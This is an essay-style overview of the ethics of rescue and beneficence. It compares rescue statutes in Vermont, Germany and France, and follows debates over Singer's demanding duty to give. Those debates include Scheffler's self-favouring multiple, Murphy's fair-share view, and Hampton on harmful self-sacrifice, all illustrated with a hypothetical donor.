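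The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay defended a similar rule in his notes on a penal code for India (1837). Suppose that a man fails to warn a traveller that a river is too swollen to cross, and the traveller drowns. Macaulay thought this was murder if the man had been posted there to give warnings or had contracted to act as a guide, but not if the traveller's only claim on him was "that of humanity". This is close to Smith's principle that positive duties come from agreements, but Macaulay also held parents liable for starving their infants and kidnappers for starving their captives, and a kidnapper has not agreed to feed his captive. Freeman complains that Macaulay was arguing about what the law *should* be, yet his rule merely repeats what English law already was.

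Macaulay's other example was a surgeon who refuses to travel from Calcutta to Meerut to save a patient, though he is the only person in India who can perform the operation. It would be absurd to hang him for murder, but a long journey is a much greater burden than a few words of warning. A rescue law also need not treat a failure to help as murder. Existing laws make it a separate and much lesser offence.

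| | Who must help | What excuses them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vermont** (Title 12, section 519) | Anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm | Danger to oneself, important duties to others, or other people already helping | A fine of $100 |
| **Germany** (Criminal Code, section 323c) | Anyone whose help is necessary in an accident, common danger or emergency | Help that one could not reasonably expect of the person, especially if it involves considerable danger or breaks another important duty | One year in prison, or a fine |
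| **France** (Penal Code, article 223-6) | Anyone who could help a person in peril, by acting or by calling for help | Risk to oneself or to others | Five years in prison and €75,000, or seven years and €100,000 if the person is under fifteen |
| **Common-law rule** | Nobody, unless a special relationship exists | Not applicable | None |

All three statutes would require you to get your clothes wet, but none would require you to accept an even chance of death. The case where you would lose a month's wages is harder. The German test is the most flexible, because a court can ask whether it was reasonable to expect you to lose so much money. The French text mentions only risk, so a heavy financial loss is not obviously an excuse, though you could phone for help and go to work if help would arrive in time. In Vermont much would depend on what counts as "reasonable assistance", but it would be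 hard to describe earning your own wages as an important duty to somebody else.

Since 2017, the German section has also made it an offence to obstruct people who are trying to help. Even Smith could accept a law against obstruction, at least where the rescuer has a right to be there.

A common objection to rescue laws is that nobody could say where the duty ends. If the passer-by must throw a rope, must the surgeon go to Meerut, and must the rich man feed the beggar? The statutes limit the duty to emergencies and limit the risk a rescuer must take. Their wording is still somewhat vague, but judges also have to decide what counts as reasonable force or careless driving, and German and French courts have worked with such wording since the mid-twentieth century.

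The remaining objection is that, in principle, the state may not use a person's body for somebody else's benefit. This is most convincing against compulsory organ donation, where the state would have to take part of the body of a person who refuses. A rescue law punishes people afterwards for not helping rather than physically forcing them to help, and it often requires only a telephone call. A fine is still force, so anyone who believes without exception that force may be used against a person only to stop that person interfering with others must reject even Vermont's $100 fine. They must also reject jury summonses and subpoenas, which compel people to spend days in court for the sake of strangers.

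## How much a duty to help may ask

Rescue laws require help only in emergencies, and most emergencies are soon over, but a moral duty to help has no such end. If a child's need is a reason to pull her out of the river, another child's need seems to be a reason to pay for the medicine that would save him, and more children will need help next month. Someone who accepts a modest duty of aid may therefore find that it takes over their life.

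### Singer's argument

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument that the duty should take up a great deal of a rich person's life. In November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
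2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, and can give a lot before they sacrifice anything of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give a lot.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Sacrificing something of comparable importance could mean causing something equally bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote an equally important good. Someone who thinks it wrong to rob a bank to feed the hungry can therefore accept the premise. The premise also doesn't require anyone to make happy people happier.

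Peter Singer proposed two forms of a duty to help. The strong form requires us to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The moderate form requires us to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, it requires us to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if our clothes get muddy. Singer believed the strong form, but offered the moderate one because he thought hardly anyone could deny it, and that even this would transform the way people live.

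Neither form makes an allowance for distance. A child nearby may be easier to help, and Singer accepted that this was once a good reason to look after the local poor first. But relief organisations can now direct a gift to a refugee ten thousand miles away almost as well as you could deliver it to a neighbour. Both forms also apply even when millions of others could help. If several people were standing around the pond doing nothing, you would not conclude that you could leave the child there too.

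Singer concluded that people are wrong to regard famine relief as charity, which is praiseworthy but optional. In his view, someone who buys new clothes to look smart, when they could wear their old ones, does wrong by not sending the money to people who are starving. He pointed out that this would not have seemed strange to Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever people have beyond their needs belongs by natural right to the poor. Singer's view only partly resembles Comte's, because Singer counts your own suffering exactly as much as anyone else's, which makes him an impartialist and not a strict altruist.

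One objection, which Singer found in Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, is that a moral code must not ask too much of ordinary people, or they may ignore all of it, including the ban on murder. Singer thought this unlikely, and added that people's idea of what is too much depends on what others do. Giving away half your income sounds absurd in a society that thinks five per cent very generous. This is also a problem for Mill's view that custom sets the minimum. In any case, the objection concerns how much to demand of other people, so someone who has understood the argument can hardly excuse herself by saying that others would not listen to it.

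### Where a donor may stop

Singer could not say how much it cost to save one life. *Our Top Charities* (2025), by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates the average cost for the money GiveWell directed in 2022–2024. Saving a life cost $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. A net costs about $6, but most children who sleep under one would have survived without it, so on these figures it takes about nine hundred nets to prevent one death. GiveWell also estimates that $1.45 billion given between 2009 and 2024 will save about 340,000 lives, at roughly $4,300 each.

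Suppose Clara lives alone, supports nobody and earns $54,000 a year after tax. Her monthly pay is $4,500, about the cost of saving a child's life. The fractions in the table are only illustrative, but anyone who compares a sacrifice with a life must have some rough figures in mind.

| What Clara's money buys | Dollars a year | How bad it would be for her to lose $4,500 of it, if a child's death counts as 1 |
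|---|---|---|
| Things she would hardly miss | 12,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Her choir, visits to her mother, savings for old age | 18,000 | 1/500 |
| A room of her own and decent food | 9,000 | 1/50 |
| What she needs to stay healthy and keep her job | 15,000 | 1 or more |

Under the moderate principle, Clara must give away the $12,000 that buys things she would hardly miss, which saves eight lives every three years. Her choir, her mother and her old age are morally significant if anything is, so the principle doesn't require her to give more. But she could also stop sooner by deciding that being well dressed is significant. Singer later accepted this criticism from the philosopher John Arthur and concluded that the moderate principle was too weak. It is also too weak because it never weighs what you would sacrifice against what you would prevent. Breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is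 morally significant, if only slightly, so the principle doesn't even require you to break that promise to save a drowning child.

Under the strong principle we do compare them, which is why it requires so much. Once Clara has given the first $12,000, giving another $4,500 will mean less singing and fewer visits home, but it will still save a child. She has to keep giving until she is living on $15,000, and she may stop there only because giving more would make her lose her health and her job, which would end her giving. By then she is giving $39,000 a year and saving twenty-six lives every three years. She should also consider working longer hours, since Singer held that we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering and should rest only as much as we need to stay effective.

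The strong principle requires Clara to give one month's pay to save one life, and then to do it again. At no point does it require a large sacrifice for a small good. What she has already given matters only because it leaves her with less. Rand had the same worry about repeated giving to beggars.

Clara may protest that she should be able to add up everything she has given, but then she must also add up the lives, and twenty-six lives outweigh one woman's three cramped and lonely years. Adding up both sides would even require more of her, because her early gifts were such small sacrifices that they lower the average per life. Her protest succeeds only if she may weigh *all* her past sacrifices against the *one* child who needs help now. Past sacrifices do seem to count once they become large. Saving a child yesterday is no excuse for leaving one in the water today to keep your trousers dry,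 but if someone had pulled children out of rivers every day for ten years, and had lost her job and her friends because of it, few people would blame her for eventually staying at home. Singer's principle does not take such past sacrifices into account.

Most people think that morality stops well short of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, it is generally agreed that ordinary morality does not require severe sacrifice, such as working as a doctor in a deadly epidemic without protective equipment. Singer answers that common opinion does not show that his argument is wrong. That is true, but we may reasonably doubt a plausible premise when it leads to a conclusion that almost nobody can believe.

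### Having a life of your own

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that such demands threaten a person's integrity. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart), he described George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If George refuses, a keener man will take the job and do more harm, so a utilitarian must advise him to accept. On the utilitarian view, you are as responsible for what you fail to prevent as for what you do, so other people's projects can require you to abandon your own. Williams thought it was unreasonable to expect a man to treat the commitment on which he had built his life as one satisfaction among many, and to give it up whenever the utilitarian calculation required. He called this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

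Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, noticed that this objection seems to apply to nearly every moral theory. If the objection is that George might *ever* have to give up his commitments, only a complete egoist can avoid it, because almost everyone else thinks that people should drop their projects when things get bad enough. Scheffler thought the real problem was that people care about their projects far more than those projects matter to the world, yet utilitarianism lets them devote time to a project only in strict proportion to its value to the world. Clara loves her choir for the music and the people in it, but under Singer's strong principle she may sing only as much as helps her keep earning and giving.

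Railton (1984) asked whether this kind of alienation defeats theories that judge acts by their results, and argued that someone who holds such a theory need not calculate all the time. Clara might do more good over her life by becoming a person who loves music wholeheartedly, and so have good reason to become one. This deals with how Clara thinks while she is singing, but not with the money the choir costs. If that money could save more lives than the choir helps her save, then on such a theory she should have become a person who does without it.

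Williams's objection works against a demand that Clara give up everything she cares about, but it is weak against the demand for the $12,000, because nobody builds a life around money they would hardly miss. Singer could add that a child who dies at three never has any projects.

The American philosopher Susan Wolf questioned whether we should admire people who do everything Singer asks. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. She did not think it particularly rational, good or desirable to aim at being one. Sider's *Wolf on Moral Saints* explains her main criticism, which was that moral virtues developed to an extreme tend to crowd out nonmoral ones. For example, a person who spends every free hour feeding the hungry has no time to learn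 the oboe.

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints are not dull. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended people by being very truthful, and saints often have an unusual capacity for joy. Adams is probably right about the famous saints, though people may remember them partly because they were unusual. But even if saints are as dull as Wolf feared, that would not answer Singer's argument, which is about what we owe to the starving. Wolf gives us a reason to doubt that a good life consists entirely of moral goodness. To show that Clara may keep her choir when the money could save a child, we need a further argument that such non-moral goods can sometimes justify not doing what would be morally best.

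### Counting yourself for more

Scheffler proposed a rule that would let Clara keep some of what matters to her. Each person may count his or her own interests for more than other people's, up to a fixed multiple, *M*. Let *L* be the total net loss to others if Clara does what she prefers instead of something that would be better overall, and let *C* be what she herself would lose by doing the better thing. She may do what she prefers if, for every better alternative,

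*L* ≤ *M* × *C*

If *L* is greater than *M* × *C* for any of them, she may not. The rule is close to impartialism if *M* is 1, and it approaches egoism as *M* grows. Scheffler never set a value for *M* and thought that any appearance of mathematical precision was artificial. Clara may also ignore the permission and give everything she can, which would be supererogatory.

With the figures in the table, *L* is 1 for each gift that Clara does not make. If *M* is 100, she may stop when her loss from the next gift would be at least a hundredth as great as the loss from a death. She gives $30,000 a year and has to give up her choir, her savings and her visits home, but she can keep her room. If *M* is 1,000, she can keep the choir as well and gives $12,000. If *M* is 10,000 or more, she need not give anything.

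The same inequality applies to the river. In the even-chance rescue, if your attempt is certain to save the stranger, *C* is half a life and *L* is one, so you may stay on the bank if *M* is 2 or more. Now suppose that *M* is again 1,000 and that the rescue would lose Clara a month's wages. If she hasn't given anything yet, losing the wages would deprive her only of things she would hardly miss, so she must save the stranger. If she has already given away her $12,000, she would have to cut back on the choir and the visits, so she may go to work instead. Many people will feel that this is wrong when the stranger is in front of her, even if they think she has given enough to charity. Scheffler's rule cannot explain why, because it treats rescue and charity alike.

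A multiple high enough to protect an ordinary life has other strange results. Suppose losing a finger is a hundredth as bad as dying. With *M* at 1,000, Clara may let ten strangers die to keep her finger. She may also save herself a minute's annoyance instead of saving someone else sixteen hours of it, as if avoiding annoyance deserved the same protection as her love of music. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* proposes an improved permission in which reasons are not in fixed proportion to values and losses. For example, the multiple could be high for the things a person organises her life around and low for conveniences.

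Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, asked why anyone should have such a permission. Scheffler based it on the fact that people have their own points of view, from which their concerns matter to them independently of how much they matter to the world. Kagan replied that this explains why people are reluctant to make sacrifices, but not why they are permitted to refuse. Singer similarly denied that we may give our interests extra weight simply because they are ours. He accepted that people should normally look after their own lives first, because society works better that way, but he thought mass starvation overrides this rule.

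Kagan is right that the permission needs a reason. The best one is probably the fact that impressed Sidgwick, that nobody else can live Clara's life for her. If she could pursue something only when doing so served everyone's purposes best, it is hard to see how she would be running that life. This suggests that *M* should be greater than 1, though it does not show that *M* should be 1,000 rather than 50, or that her choir matters more than a child.

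Kagan's second objection is more damaging. Scheffler's inequality depends only on the size of the losses, not on how they come about. Kagan pointed out that if you need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, the same multiple seems to let you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Likewise, if Clara has given away the $12,000 and *M* is 1,000, she may refuse to spend another $4,500 on saving a life, but by the same calculation she may kill someone to gain $4,500 for the choir and her visits home.

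Scheffler replied in a later essay that the agent's sacrifice is not equal in the two cases. Keeping money you already have might bring some guilt, but a murderer risks horror, shame, prison and the loss of everyone who loved him, so he gives up very little by not killing. This is true of most people, but the argument would permit killing by someone who felt no remorse and was sure of escaping. Scheffler saw this and added that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they failed to give much to strangers. But that concerns a general practice, while the inequality applies to individual acts.

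His better reply was to change the rule so that you may favour yourself only in ways that do not harm others. He had proposed this version in his 1977 doctoral thesis, then abandoned it because he saw no reason to treat harming as worse than failing to help in these cases without treating it as worse in general. He later came to think there was a reason, because people can learn and obey a ban on harming more easily than a demand to prevent harm, and because such a ban fits the way we ordinarily hold people responsible. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line once we accept that people need not always do what is best. Anyone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die, as Michael Moore does, can draw it there more easily. But Clara's permission to keep her money then no longer depends only on the size of the losses.

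### When other people do nothing

Clara might also complain that she would have to give far less if everyone else gave something. Singer discussed this argument in 1972. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. If everyone in circumstances like Singer's gave £5, there would be enough. Nobody seems to have a reason to give more than others in the same position, so perhaps he need only give £5.

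Singer replied that this conclusion holds only if the others give their £5. They won't, so a larger gift will prevent suffering that would otherwise happen. He also acknowledged that if everyone gave as much as possible, the refugees would receive more than they could use, and some of the sacrifice would be wasted. But this happens only if people all give at once without knowing what others are doing, since those who give later can see how much is still needed.

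The legal and political philosopher Liam Murphy thought that Singer's reply missed the real problem, which was unfairness to people who do their part and then have to do other people's too. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) argued that complaining about excessive demands amounts to little more than defending the status quo. He regarded helping others as a shared project, and proposed that its demands on each person should not rise when others fail to contribute. "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share," he wrote, in a passage that *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes before criticising the idea.

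Suppose $1,500 a year from everyone as well off as Clara would meet the need. On Murphy's view, she must give that amount, enough to save one life every three years. She may keep the rest, even things she would hardly miss.

*fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a blog post, replies that if Clara should not have to suffer because of other people's failings, neither should the child, who will suffer far more. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests Murphy's rule on a case in which Jane and John come across two drowning children. Each could save one child with little sacrifice, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane need not save the second child. This conclusion is very hard to believe, because although Jane has every right to be angry with John, the child has not treated her unfairly.

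Horton still thought that fairness mattered. Murphy had conceded that a principle requiring extra from everyone who complies is not unfair in the usual sense, because it treats everybody alike. Horton compared such a principle to a prison warden who promises a man extra rations for a month's extra work, then demands another month when the first is over. The warden could not defend himself by saying that he treats all his prisoners this way. But some complaints of unfairness are stronger than others. The complaint should give way when the extra burden is small and a life depends on it, as in Jane's case, and may succeed when the burden is heavy.

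This makes more sense than a fixed limit. If Clara would have lost only some clothes and a newer phone, she could hardly tell a mother that she had let the child die because other people had not paid for their share of the nets. It is less clear that she must stop visiting her own mother because her neighbours will give up nothing. Her complaint that others do not pay their share also gives her a reason to press for government aid, which would spread the burden through taxes. Singer supported government aid too, but he doubted that governments would do more if people stopped giving privately, since they might conclude that nobody cared.

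### People taught to neglect themselves

Many women have learned to keep too little for themselves, but most arguments about how much Clara may keep assume that people are inclined to keep too much. The American psychologist Carol Gilligan, in *In a Different Voice* (1982), described women who thought that being good meant looking after others and that considering themselves was selfish. In her view, they matured morally when they came to include themselves among the people they should care for. She also reported how two eleven-year-olds answered a question about conflicts between responsibility to oneself and to others. Jake said that about a quarter should go to others and the rest to yourself, while Amy said that it depended on the situation.

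Gilligan's admirers often praised women's readiness to care, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* reports that other feminists feared such praise would perpetuate women's oppression. Theorists who build "feminine" emotions into morality may fail to challenge the old idea that women are essentially emotional and men rational.

In *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*, Hampton (1993) attacked the assumption that self-sacrifice is always admirable. She described a woman she called Terry, who was pregnant with twins and looked after two boisterous small boys while her husband worked long hours at a law firm. After the first three months, she was plainly exhausted. One twin died, and the other was born three months early with serious medical problems. Hampton blamed the husband for not helping. A friend defended him, explaining that women in her circle accepted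 that they should do most of the childcare and housework.

Jean Hampton, an American philosopher, thought that such a woman might be acting wrongly, not just unwisely. In *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*, a review of Hampton's collected essays, Matravers explains her view that people must respect themselves morally. They need a proper sense of their equal value as human beings, of what any human being needs to flourish, and of what they need as the particular people they are. A choice to care for others is authentic only if it fits these needs and leaves room for activities that express who the person is. Hampton could then distinguish someone who cares for her family because she loves them from someone whose family exploits her, even if both do the same chores, though she knew that this is easier to do on paper.

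This resembles Rand's complaint that altruism teaches people that they have no right to live for their own sake. But Hampton was not an egoist. In a note to her essay, she agreed with Kant that morality requires us to serve others despite our own interests, but added that this service is commendable only if it has the right connection to the person's will and sense of who she is. An egoist can tell Terry to stop because she would be better off, but must also tell her husband to carry on if the arrangement suits him. Hampton thought that Terry's worth gives other people reasons as well, so her husband wrongs her by letting her wear herself out.

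In *The Wisdom of the Egoist*, Hampton (1997) remarked that philosophers usually place self-interest outside morality. She mentioned the founder of Mothers Matter, who joked that mothers feel guilty about running through the park in spring when there is laundry to do. In 1993 she had suggested that philosophers are one-sided about this partly because, until recently, nearly all of them were men, who saw that they needed to think more about others but did not notice that many people need a different correction.

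Hampton's argument succeeds against Comte, who would have told Terry that her tiredness mattered only because it made her less useful. It is weaker against Singer, since an impartialist would count Terry's exhaustion fully and tell her husband to come home earlier. It also does not excuse Clara from giving up things she would hardly miss, because she would not lose herself by keeping her old phone. But it helps explain why the choir deserves more protection than a sum of satisfactions would give it. Singing is part of who Clara is, and she would lose some of herself if she gave up everything of that kind.

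Terry's case also shows who bears the burden when others do not do their share. If she did only half of the work at home and her husband did none, the boys would go without meals, so Murphy's limit does not help her. She will probably do his half too, and perhaps she should while the boys are small. A rule that the willing must make up for the unwilling therefore demands most from people brought up to be willing. Hampton put part of the blame on societies that persistently make people of one sex, class or race choose between those they love and their own development. She did not conclude that people like Terry should stop caring for their families. If Terry has to cook every night because nobody else will, her husband has done her an injustice, and her friends should tell him so instead of admiring her devotion.
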